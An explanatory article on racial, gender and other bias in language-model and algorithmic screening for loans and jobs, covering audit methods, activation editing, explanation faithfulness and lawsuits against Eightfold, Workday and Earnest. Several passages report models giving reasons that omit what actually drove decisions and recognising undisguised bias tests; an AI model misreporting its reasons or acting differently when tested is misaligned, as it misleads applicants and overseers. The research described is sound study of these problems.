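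The underwriting systems did not take race into account, yet they approved fewer minority applicants. A paired-application test that changed only race would show no gap in such a system, because nothing the system used would change. Passing the test means that race did not directly affect the decision, but approval rates can still differ widely between groups.

### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from the models. Bowen and colleagues reran their main test on GPT-4 Turbo three months later with the same prompt and settings, and the approval gap had grown from 8.5 to 13.5 points. A lender that had not chosen a new model still could not have relied on its April results in July.

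The form of the question might also matter. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested this with five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated job, loan and emergency medical files from one to five, gave yes-or-no decisions, or ranked them four at a time. The researchers planned 36 comparisons between racial or gender groups before collecting data, and none showed a clear difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the racial gap was 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

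This doesn't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues. Both studies tested Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black names by about one point in the larger audit. If the other four models had no gap, averaging all five would reduce that to 0.2 points, which Vohra and Ravikiran's test could easily have missed. Their rankings of loan files were also too imprecise to rule out a small penalty.

Being listed first raised a candidate by about 0.11 places in the rankings, an effect at least as large as any the researchers measured for race or gender. If an audit happened to list White candidates first more often, the auditors could mistake this effect for racial bias. Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a similar mistake when rewording the prompt seemed to reverse the racial gap. The Black and White names had appeared on different applications, and the reversal disappeared when they compared results for the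 same applications.

Models can often recognise an undisguised test of bias. When four applications differed only in names suggesting race, the models ranked them equally every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also gave equal ranks to applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. The study therefore relied on rankings that disguised the test by also varying the quality of the applications. Without being asked, the models identified only 2% of those as tests of bias.

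More realistic prompts can widen or narrow the gaps between groups. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) added company details and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Models that had seemed fair then favoured Black and female candidates, with differences in interview rates of up to 12%, even though the prompts warned against bias. The models' stated reasoning did not reveal the bias. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), racial gaps in mortgage recommendations were generally smaller when the prompt included more financial information. More information about an applicant may give a model better reasons for its decision, while a strict limit on acceptances forces it to choose between candidates who are nearly equal.

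*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) shows that a study's conclusion can depend on which signal of race it uses. A name is an imprecise signal because it can also suggest social class, as *AgentFairBench* (2026) notes. If a model rejects Jamal but accepts Greg, it may be responding to assumptions about race, class or both.

Names other than the applicant's can also affect a decision. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents for mortgage lending, inserted payments from people with English and non-English names into bank statements. On average, the models were 58 percentage points more likely to classify a payment as foreign if the sender's name was not English. Suppose an applicant's sister sends her $2,000 from the same city. If the agent flags the payment as foreign, the lender might ask for extra documents or exclude the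 money from her savings. An audit that changed only the applicant's name would miss this effect.

### Testing a system whose prompt is secret

Experiments run outside an employer or lender can't show how often it treats applicants differently because of their names. If a model favoured the same group under dozens of realistic prompts, it would be reasonable to suspect that it also did so under a company's undisclosed prompt, but the published results for most models are too inconsistent to support that inference.

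Outsiders can instead send paired applications to the company itself, as Kline and colleagues did. This tests the whole process, including any human review, without revealing the prompt. But detecting a small gap takes many applications. If 5% of pairs received different answers, a researcher would need about 3,900 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of one percentage point. Kline and colleagues sent at most 500 pairs to each company. A sample of that size could reveal severe discrimination but would probably miss a gap as small as those in most newer models.

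The company could run 3,900 pairs through its own system far more easily. It would need to use its real prompt and typical files, vary the signals of race and gender, and repeat the test whenever the model or prompt changed. It could also plant a known bias in some of the results, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, to check that the test could find it. Their method reliably detected large planted biases but not the smallest, so a result of "no bias found" should always include the smallest gap the test could have reliably detected.

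Internal records can reveal problems that paired applications can't. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined about 80,000 personal loans from a US online lending platform that used a predictive model without race or gender as inputs. The platform earned less on loans to men and to Black borrowers, which suggests it charged them too little for their risk. The paper traced this to the model, which overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. But profits can be measured only on loans the platform made, so they reveal little about whether it refused the right people.

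## Whether the reasons given are the real reasons

A US lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice giving the specific, principal reasons. The rule presumes that the lender knows those reasons. CDIA, the trade association for credit reporting companies, quotes the official commentary on the rule, under which a lender must "disclose the actual reasons for denial" even if the applicant may not see how a factor relates to creditworthiness.

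A lender with a simple predictive model can use arithmetic to meet a requirement to explain a refusal. Suppose an applicant falls below the cut-off after losing 35 points for missed payments, 20 for a short credit history and 5 for her income. The lender gives the two largest deductions, missed payments and short credit history, as its reasons. A language model produces no such tally, so the lender has to find another way to check whether the model's stated reasons are the real ones.

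### Whether complexity is an excuse

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that interprets the lending rules, stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. The CFPB added in *Circular 2023-03* (2023) that ticking a reason on its sample form is enough only if the reason is specific and was a principal reason for the refusal.

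The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, in a batch of 67 guidance documents. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which the withdrawal did not change. The National Consumer Law Center's online library records that withdrawal but none for the CFPB's 2023 circular. A lender that used complexity as an excuse would probably still be breaking the regulation, but it might expect less trouble from the agency than in 2022.

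### How an explanation can miss the cause

Researchers call a model's explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. They often study the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

An explanation written after the decision, like ChatGPT's grant rationales, cannot have caused it. Asking for the reasoning first helps because the reasoning can then affect the decision, but an applicant's postcode can still affect the reasoning. It might make the model slightly more likely to describe her income as "tight" rather than "adequate", and a refusal would then follow logically from that description.

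This can happen without the model concealing anything. Training may make the problem worse if the developer rewards only correct final answers, because the model is then not rewarded for accurately describing how it reached them. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites research in which this kind of training reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady.

### A refusal that cites income

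Suppose a woman who earns $3,900 a month asks for a $15,000 loan. The lender's language model recommends refusal, and the letter gives the reason as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". An analyst at the lender changes only the postcode in her file and runs the model again. The model now recommends approval, and its output describes the same income as "steady and sufficient".

One reversal could be chance, so the analyst runs four versions of the file 100 times each.

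| Monthly income | Refusals with her real postcode | Refusals with the other postcode |
|---|---|---|
| $3,900 | 84 | 22 |
| $4,500 | 71 | 15 |

Changing the postcode prevents 62 refusals in 100, while an extra $600 a month prevents 13. The letter is partly accurate, because income made some difference, but it omits the postcode, which mattered far more in this comparison. If the applicant acted on the letter and spent a year raising her income to $4,500, the model would still refuse her 71 times in 100.

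The ranking of the reasons depends on which changes the analyst tests. Adding $3,000 to the applicant's monthly income might have affected the result more than changing the postcode did. A sensible approach would be to replace each fact in turn with the value for a typical approved applicant, and list the facts whose replacement changes the result most often.

The reason missing from the letter, the applicant's postcode, is also the one most likely to cause the lender legal trouble. Postcodes often correlate with race, so she might have consulted a lawyer if the letter had mentioned hers.

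### Race and gender in hiring explanations

Karvonen and Marks found that their more realistic hiring prompts produced racial and gender gaps in the models' decisions. They searched the models' written reasoning for the cause, using keywords and a review by GPT-4o. In the conditions where the decisions were clearly biased, neither method found any justification that mentioned race or gender.

The researchers then tested Claude Sonnet 4, which its developer had trained to reason at length. Changing the signals of race or gender flipped the model's decision on 63 résumés, and its reasoning never acknowledged those signals. In one pair, "Tamika Williams" and "Todd Baker" had the same résumé, with about 20 years of IT experience, much of it military. The researchers told the model that more than 200 people had applied for 20 interviews. Claude noted the military background and the unpolished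 résumé both times. It called Williams's skills transferable and recommended an interview, but rejected Baker partly for his lack of experience at modern technology companies.

The different verdicts in that one pair could be due to chance. Karvonen and Marks found stronger evidence by altering the models' internal activity. As a model reads a file, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers had four open-weight models read invented decision scenarios that differed in the person's race or gender, and averaged the activations for each group. Subtracting one group's average from another's gave them a direction in each model's activations that tracked race or gender.

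They then cancelled the signal while the model read real résumés. If *v* is the model's activation, *u* the direction for race, *p* the position of *v* along that direction and *b* the midpoint between the two groups, the edited activation is:

*v* − (*p* − *b*)*u*

For example, if files from Black applicants averaged 3 along this direction and files from White applicants averaged −1, the edit would move every file to the midpoint, 1, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers did this for race and gender at every layer of the model, for every piece of text.

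The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below one. The edit also worked on résumés without names, where the only sign of race was an alumni group at a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. Because the directions came from a separate set of invented scenarios, this is good evidence that the models' internal representation of an applicant's race affected verdicts for which they gave other reasons in writing.

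As a side effect, the edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. It also raised Gemma 3 12B's average acceptance rate in the realistic setting from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but closing gaps of at most 12 points should not require a rise of 13.5 points. An employer that used this method would need to check which applicants the model now accepted, as well as whether the gap had closed.

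### Race inside lending models

In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik used a similar method on five open-weight models from the summer of 2024. They created 197 mortgage applicants whose finances resembled those in real applications, and asked each model what interest rate to offer. When the file stated the applicant's race, all five models offered the Black version a higher rate on average, by 0.05 to 0.32 percentage points. On the average loan of $285,000, the largest gap would cost the borrower about $900 in the first year.

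One study traced race inside language models by comparing their activations, layer by layer, on pairs of sentences such as "A Black man with good credit applied for a loan" and the same sentence about a white man. It then looked for the same pattern in files that named only the applicant's university. In Mistral v0.3, the pattern spiked at the words "Howard" and "BYU" (Brigham Young University) and was weak elsewhere. The model was therefore treating the university as a sign of race, although a lender reading the file would see no mention of race. The comparison may not measure racial bias alone, because almost all BYU students belong to the Latter-day Saint church and the model could also have reacted to religion.

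Adding or subtracting some of the race pattern inside the models reduced the gaps by about a third on average. In Llama 3.1 70B, with race stated, the average difference in rates fell from 0.32 points to about 0.10, and the number of applicants whose two versions got different rates fell from 31 to 10. But no model reached zero, and in one test on Mistral the number of such applicants rose from 58 to 72 even though the average difference shrank.

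Cook and Kazinnik doubt that a lender can fix such bias with instructions in the prompt, because race seems to be deeply embedded in the models. They fear that instructions may mask the bias instead. Tests of such instructions have had mixed results. In the mortgage experiment described earlier, one added sentence removed GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap. Karvonen and Marks tried four anti-bias instructions, which worked on simple hiring prompts but failed when the prompts included details about the company. A lender that relies on an instruction should at least test it with its own full prompt and real files.

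A different limit applies to editing activations: someone has to know what to remove. For example, removing a model's direction for race does not remove its preference for formal prose.

### How often models mention what influenced them

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for influences that nobody had thought to test. They showed a language model a few dozen of the files and asked it what might affect the decisions, then ran a paired-application test on each suggestion. They reported a feature as a hidden influence if it clearly changed the verdicts and the model making the decisions cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the verdict flipped.

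The models' decisions varied with writing style and apparent English proficiency, as well as with race, gender and religion. Two Gemma models approved formally written loan applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often than informal ones. Those two and Gemini 2.5 Flash also favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English, by 2.1 to 4.8 points. An applicant with modest English could be refused a loan partly for that reason and receive a letter that gives her debts as the reason instead.

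To check the method, the researchers instructed a Gemma model to apply certain biases secretly and others openly. The method detected 34 of the 40 secret biases and never flagged an open one as secret. It can still miss biases, because it counts a feature as mentioned even if the model mentions it only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast often did this in the loan test, describing demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Such a remark doesn't prove that the detail had no effect on the decision, but it does show a reviewer that the model picked up the detail.

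Most other research measures faithfulness with planted hints. A researcher might add to a multiple-choice question that a professor favours answer C. If the model then switches to C, the researcher checks whether its reasoning mentions the professor. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models revealed their use of hints in only 1% to 20% of cases. It also cites Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), in which the figures for 12 open-weight models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Among these models, training method predicted faithfulness better than size did.

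At the highest rate of mentioning hints, 89.9%, explanations would omit the hint in about 100 of every 1,000 decisions that depended on one. At the lowest rate, they would omit it in about 600. Omissions could be more common in loan and job decisions, since a model may be more likely to mention a professor's opinion than an applicant's religion, which Claude Sonnet 4 seldom cited in the loan test described earlier.

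It is unclear whether models trained to reason give more honest explanations. *Lie to Me* describes an earlier study that found them substantially more faithful than ordinary models, but only for hints about what the user believed. Arcuschin and colleagues compared a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, with a related model without that training. On loan applications, the two had the same number of hidden influences.

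The reasoning a model writes for itself may also differ from the explanation it gives the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies this gap in open-weight models, and *Lie to Me* cites evidence that the reasoning may be more faithful than the explanation. A lender that stores only the final explanation could be discarding the more faithful record.

Model developers give buyers little help in judging whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones. In November 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* found that no leading developer reported a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind's safety framework reports do not cover it systematically. Outsiders can run some tests themselves, as Mayne and colleagues did on 18 leading models.

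### Scores that applicants never see

A person who gets a doubtful explanation can at least dispute it, but many rejected job applicants get no explanation and don't know that software scored them.

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, two Californians with backgrounds in science and technology, applied for jobs in 2025 through software made by Eightfold. Neither got an interview, according to AI Law Wiki's *Kistler v Eightfold AI Inc*. They sued Eightfold in a California court on 20 January 2026. "I think I deserve to know what's being collected about me," Kistler told the New York Times, as the National Law Review reports.

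*Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (Kistler and Bhaumik, 2026) alleges that Eightfold builds a hidden profile of each applicant from the application, social media, location data, internet activity and tracking cookies, and infers traits such as attitudes and intelligence. Eightfold then allegedly scores the applicant from 0 to 5 for "likelihood of success". The plaintiffs say employers typically review only the highest-ranked applicants and often discard the others before anyone reads their applications. The labels on a profile can include "team player" and "introvert", according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

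The plaintiffs say a "proprietary Large Language Model" processes this information, but it is doubtful that one produces the score itself. In the study by Anzenberg and colleagues described earlier, Eightfold's own researchers presented the company's Match Score as an alternative to language models. It is therefore safer to read the case as evidence about hidden scoring in general.

The suit is based on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, not on a claim that the scores are biased or wrong. The act covers more than credit. A "consumer report" can be any communication from a consumer reporting agency about someone's character, reputation or personal characteristics that helps an employer decide whether to hire them. A company is such an agency if it regularly assembles or evaluates information about people, for a fee, to supply reports to others. It must then obtain certain assurances from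 the employers that buy its reports, and let people see and correct what it reports about them. Kistler and Bhaumik say Eightfold did neither.

If they are right, employers would have duties too. Anyone who rejects a person partly because of a consumer report must send them a notice, and the CFPB says this applies to employers, landlords and insurers, among others. The act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, according to the National Law Review, so one violation for each of a million applicants would cost between $100 million and $1 billion.

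Eightfold denies the allegations and says its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers". It had the case moved to federal court in March 2026, according to the news site AI CERTs, and asked the judge to dismiss it in April. Eightfold argued that it makes software employers build into their own systems for internal use, and that the act does not apply to software that analyses what applicants themselves provide (MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026)). *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* notes that the court might also consider the act's exemption for information solely about a company's own dealings with a person.

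There is no reported ruling on the motion. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, still treated the question as open on 1 October.

Much will probably depend on where the data comes from. If Eightfold's software only compares an application with a job description, it resembles a spreadsheet the employer bought. If it adds facts from elsewhere, it is much more like a background check. Eightfold's statement does not rule out a case in between, because data "provided by our customers" could include one employer's data used to help score another employer's applicants. Under a 2024 CFPB circular that the plaintiffs cite, using other employers' data in this way could make a company a consumer reporting agency, though such guidance does not bind a court.

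Even a complete victory might not give applicants an explanation. Kistler could learn that she scored 2.5 and that her profile had the wrong job title, and ask Eightfold to correct it. She might still not know whether the title had lowered her score.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

EU law goes further for automated decisions. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was actually good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken EU data protection law by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", or at least to explain properly why it couldn't. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the EU's Court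 of Justice (CJEU) what the company had to tell her.

The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be a suitable method.

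A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must show that part to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a blanket exclusion on explanations that would reveal a trade secret. SCHUFA had cited trade secrecy when it refused to tell OQ how it weighted her data. After this ruling, a company in its position would have to put that argument to an authority or a court.

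The words "actually applied" are a problem for anyone who relies on a language model's explanation of its own decision. In the postcode example, a lender that forwarded the model's paragraph about income would not have described what decided the case. It could do so by reporting that, according to its reruns, the model would probably have approved the loan with the other postcode. The lender should not ask the model what would have changed the decision, since Arcuschin and colleagues cite research showing that language models answer that question unreliably. The ruling also applies only to automated decisions, so a company may try to avoid it by citing a human signature on the decision.

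### Who can test a reason

The tests differ mainly in how much access they need.

| Test | What it can reveal | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Change the stated reason, such as income, and rerun the file | Whether the stated reason mattered | The file, the real prompt and the same model |
| Change a suspected factor, such as the postcode, and rerun the file | Whether something unstated mattered | The same |
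| Search automatically for unstated factors | Influences that nobody suspected | The same, with many files and the model's explanations |
| Cut short the written reasoning, or insert a mistake, and see whether the answer changes | Whether the answer depended on the reasoning | Control over the reasoning text |
| Edit the model's activations | Whether its internal sense of race, for example, affected the verdict | The model's weights |

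The lender or employer can run the first three or have its vendor run them. A regulator or a court could order them. Academics can run them on the same public model, but they have to guess the prompt. Only the developer can edit the activations of a closed model such as Claude or GPT, while anyone with suitable computers can edit those of an open-weight model. Cook and Kazinnik see this as one reason for lenders to run open-weight models on their own machines.

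The applicant has more reason than anyone to doubt the letter, but she has the least access to the system. She can't see the prompt, and she can't honestly apply again with a different postcode to test whether the decision changes. She can ask for an explanation, and in the EU she can take a dispute about trade secrets to a data protection authority.

By then it may be too late to check, because the company that hosts a model can change or withdraw it, and rerunning the comparisons on its successor would explain the successor's decision rather than the original one. A lender can avoid this by running the comparisons before it sends the letter, or by keeping the file, the prompt and a copy of an open-weight model. The four versions in the postcode example would take 400 runs for a single applicant, which a lender could easily automate.

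## Who is held responsible for an automated rejection

Up to three companies may contribute to an automated rejection. A developer trains the language model, a vendor builds a screening product around it, and an employer, insurer or lender chooses the settings and sends the rejection letter. With predictive software, one company often fills the first two roles, and a lender that builds its own model fills all three.

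Suppose a 52-year-old accountant applies for a job at midnight and receives a rejection at 12:40. The employer can say that it bought a product the vendor described as fair and can't see how it works. The vendor can say that the employer chose the criteria and was free to ignore the score. The developer can say that it sells a general-purpose model and never saw the job advertisement. All three statements may be true. The model might slightly mark down applicants with old graduation dates, the vendor might have included "up-to-date" skills as a criterion in its prompt, and the employer might read only the top 50 applications. She would need records from all three companies to find out which of these kept her from getting an interview.

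Organisations that use the software have the weakest grounds for denying responsibility. The judge in the humanities grants case treated ChatGPT's classifications as the government's own. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. Vendors' liability is less settled and is at issue in *Mobley v. Workday*.

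### Derek Mobley's rejections

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that used Workday's platform, and that all of them rejected him. Some rejections arrived outside business hours and within an hour of his application, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

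Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers in February 2023. Each employer had rejected him only once or a few times, which proves very little, but all the rejections involved Workday's software.

His surviving claims are based on disparate impact, so he has to show that a protected group did significantly worse, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the difference. He doesn't have to prove intent. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because he had not adequately supported these claims or explained why employment law covered Workday. She let the disparate impact claims in his revised complaint proceed that July.

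### Why the judge called Workday an agent

US employment discrimination laws apply to employers, their agents and employment agencies. Mobley argued that Workday was an employment agency, a business that finds workers for employers. Lin rejected that argument because nothing suggested that Workday recruited candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). But she accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, since they had allegedly given it part of their traditional job of rejecting or advancing candidates.

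Lin's reasoning would not make every software company an employer's agent. In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), she said that software that only applies an employer's own criteria is like a spreadsheet. If an employer sorted applicants by age in a spreadsheet and refused to interview the older ones, the company that made the spreadsheet would not be liable as the employer's agent. Workday allegedly did more by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

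The same distinction could matter for language models. An employer that tells a model to reject anyone without a nursing licence is using it much like a spreadsheet. If the employer asks for the ten most promising nurses, the model has to supply the criteria for "promising", which looks far more like delegation. It would still be unclear whether the employer had delegated the decision to the vendor alone or also to the model's developer, with which it may have no contract. *Mobley* is unlikely to settle this, because Workday is the only defendant.

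The applicants suing Eightfold argue that the vendor is a consumer reporting agency with its own legal duties, so their argument does not depend on whether it acted as the employers' agent.

### The age claim and the people who joined it

On 16 May 2025 Lin gave preliminary certification to a "collective" of people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and been denied an employment recommendation. A denial counts only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application and the result reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection.

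One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the job posting and the application and grades the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin thought a "low" grade could count as a denied recommendation, but left the parties to work out the cutoff. In July 2025 she also included applicants processed by HiredScore, a company Workday acquired in 2024.

The case against Workday is a collective action, not a certified class action as some news reports say. People must opt in to a collective action, and more than 15,000 have done so here, whereas a class action can include everyone who fits the definition unless they opt out. Preliminary certification requires little more than plausible allegations, and its only effect is that the court sends notices to people who may wish to join. Workday was right to call the decision a "preliminary, procedural ruling" that relies on allegations,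 not evidence (IBTimes UK, *Workday Hit With Lawsuit*).

Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform during the period. That figure includes rejections by recruiters who had never switched on an AI feature, so it does not measure how many people Workday's AI rejected.

### The rulings of 2026

Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have taken that view. Lin rejected the argument on 6 March, partly because the federal agency that enforces the law has long held that it covers applicants, according to HR Dive (2026). In the same ruling, she dismissed some claims under California law and a disability claim by Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, but let the plaintiffs revise them.

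Lin allowed the revised claims to proceed on 22 June. Workday had argued that California's law did not apply, but Lin found it sufficient that Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters. Hughes now alleges that hiring algorithms can treat medical leave, or employment gaps that fit a course of treatment, as signs of poor health.

Workday argued that its liability as an agent under California law should depend on whether its customers were liable. In the June order, Lin disagreed and held that an agent is directly liable for its own part in the regulated activity, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Other vendors operating from California therefore can't escape such a claim just by arguing that the employer is responsible.

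| Claim or theory | Judge Lin's rulings so far |
|---|---|
| Workday is an employment agency | Dismissed in July 2024 |
| Workday discriminated intentionally | Dismissed in July 2024 |
| Workday's tools have a disparate impact, under federal law | Allowed in July 2024; age claims by applicants upheld in March 2026 |
| Workday broke California's discrimination law | Dismissed in part in March 2026; revised claims allowed in June |
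| The tools disadvantaged Hughes because of her disability | Dismissed in March 2026; revised claim allowed in June |
| The tools disadvantaged FaithLinh Rowe as an Asian American | Dismissed in June 2026 |
| Workday is liable as an employer because it used the tools to hire its own staff | Struck out in June 2026 |

The last two failed because the plaintiffs had added them without the court's permission, not because Lin found them wrong on the evidence.

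*Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in July the judge refused to let Workday appeal the age question immediately, because an early appeal would not end the case sooner. An appeals court could still side with Workday later. The collective rests entirely on the federal age claim, so more than 15,000 people could spend years in the case before learning that the law never covered them.

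On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the collective, which would leave its members to sue individually. It also opposed the plaintiffs' separate request to represent nationwide classes for claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday says these classes would include millions of people. Lin is due to hear both matters on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

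### What nobody has proved about Workday's software

It isn't publicly established whether the software can reject an applicant without an employer's involvement. The plaintiffs quote Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Workday says its AI can't do this alone, and that employers can switch the AI features off or ignore them. The speed of Mobley's rejections suggests automation, but not necessarily AI. An employer's own rule, such as rejecting anyone who answers "no" to a question about a licence, could reject an applicant just as quickly. Under Lin's distinction, software applying such a rule would be treated like a spreadsheet.

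Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the collective. According to its lawyers, the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not.

That is a strong argument about who belongs in the collective but a weak one about whether the features discriminate. If a feature halved an older applicant's chance of an interview from 4% to 2%, rejection or silence would rise only from 96 to 98 in every 100 applications, and applicants' experiences at the two kinds of employer would seem almost identical.

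Workday told HR Dive that its recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify" characteristics such as race, age or disability. This would be a good answer to a claim of intentional discrimination, but a weaker one to a claim of disparate impact, because a tool that doesn't use age can still disadvantage older people through graduation dates or the names of outdated software.

It is also unclear whether any of the disputed features uses a language model. Lin's 2025 order describes Candidate Skills Match as AI that extracts and compares skills, which either a language model or older text-reading software could do. The case is therefore good evidence of how courts may treat vendors, but not of what happens to applicants when language models are used to screen them.

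### What discovery has kept hidden

To test the age claim properly, an analyst would compare the grades of older and younger applicants with similar qualifications, then check whether low grades led to fewer interviews. Workday's systems store the records needed, but the employers own them under its contracts.

In 2025 Lin thought Workday could probably access enough of this data to notify applicants, because its contracts allow access under a court order. She suggested estimating applicants' ages from their graduation years. But on 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data as evidence. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she reasoned Workday did not control the data because it had no legal right to obtain it on demand. Some outside organisations the plaintiffs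 had subpoenaed said the plaintiffs should get the data from Workday instead. Beeler encouraged everyone to cooperate.

Six months later, Workday argued that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age, because the data from discovery did not include it, and had declined to give an opinion on causation. The missing analysis weakens the plaintiffs' case, but it is not evidence that the software is fair.

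Workday has tested Candidate Skills Match for bias. Beeler ruled that it could keep the data, the testing code and the results secret under attorney-client privilege, because its lawyers had selected the data and the tests were done for legal advice. She also held that Workday had not waived the privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a public fact sheet. Maatman and his colleagues at the law firm Duane Morris advise other companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests. A company that follows this advice can tell customers that it tests for bias without disclosing the results.

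The plaintiffs won access to Workday's reports to the government on the make-up of its workforce. Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff, so Beeler considered the reports relevant to whether the company knew of demographic disparities. But such reports can't show whether a tool caused a disparity.

Discovery revealed far more in the humanities grants case, including the exact prompt. But when a company has to hand over documents, as UnitedHealth does, they usually go to the opposing lawyers, and the public sees only what the parties file openly in court.

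### The Earnest settlement

Earnest, a US student lender, used its own models, so it could not blame a vendor. In July 2025 it agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

The main model in dispute was a scorecard for people refinancing student loans. Earnest's staff chose the factors and weights they thought would predict default, and applicants with higher scores got lower interest rates. Until September 2017, one factor was the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. Two nurses with the same income and debts could get different scores because former students of one nurse's college had defaulted more often. The state alleged that this factor penalised Black and Hispanic applicants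 more often than White applicants.

Under a separate rule, Earnest automatically refused anyone without at least a green card, which grants permanent residence in the US. The lender applied the rule before considering whether the person could repay, and kept it until June 2023.

People made some of the disputed decisions. Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could override the model on approvals and interest rates, although the company's written policy required a senior officer or committee to approve exceptions. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the underwriters had a five-page list of factors to consider but no written guidance on how to balance them. An underwriter could, for example, give a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm. The state alleged that applicants with similar finances sometimes got different results,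 and that Earnest later designed a model for new student loans at least partly to reproduce its earlier decisions. Human discretion was therefore part of the alleged problem, and the later model could have repeated the underwriters' biases on every application.

The state also alleged that Earnest's adverse action notices were sometimes wrong. Employees picked the reasons for a refusal from a drop-down menu that, at various times, left out factors the models used, such as the applicant's college. If the real reason wasn't on the menu, they chose another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the underwriting model had refused the applicant, without any insight into its decision. The applicant could therefore receive a plausible but false reason. A language model could also produce one, but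 here an employee had picked it from a list.

Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no violation. No court ruled on the allegations. The attorney general may use the money to compensate borrowers but doesn't have to, and the agreement leaves private parties free to sue.

The required changes are more detailed than the payment. Earnest must:

- test its underwriting models and automatic refusal rules every year for compliance with fair lending law;
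- keep an inventory of its models, including the data used to train them, their settings and the dates of use;
- keep records of each underwriting decision for four years;
- use interpretable models, and be able to check the accuracy of every reason on every adverse action notice;
- stop using the Cohort Default Rate, school rankings and the green card rule;
- report to the attorney general on its compliance, first after an internal review and then annually for three years.

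The settlement's definition of an "Artificial Intelligence Model" is broad enough to cover a language model, though the settlement doesn't mention one. The same terms would therefore apply if Earnest began using one to assess borrowers, and the requirement to check every reason would then be especially hard to meet.

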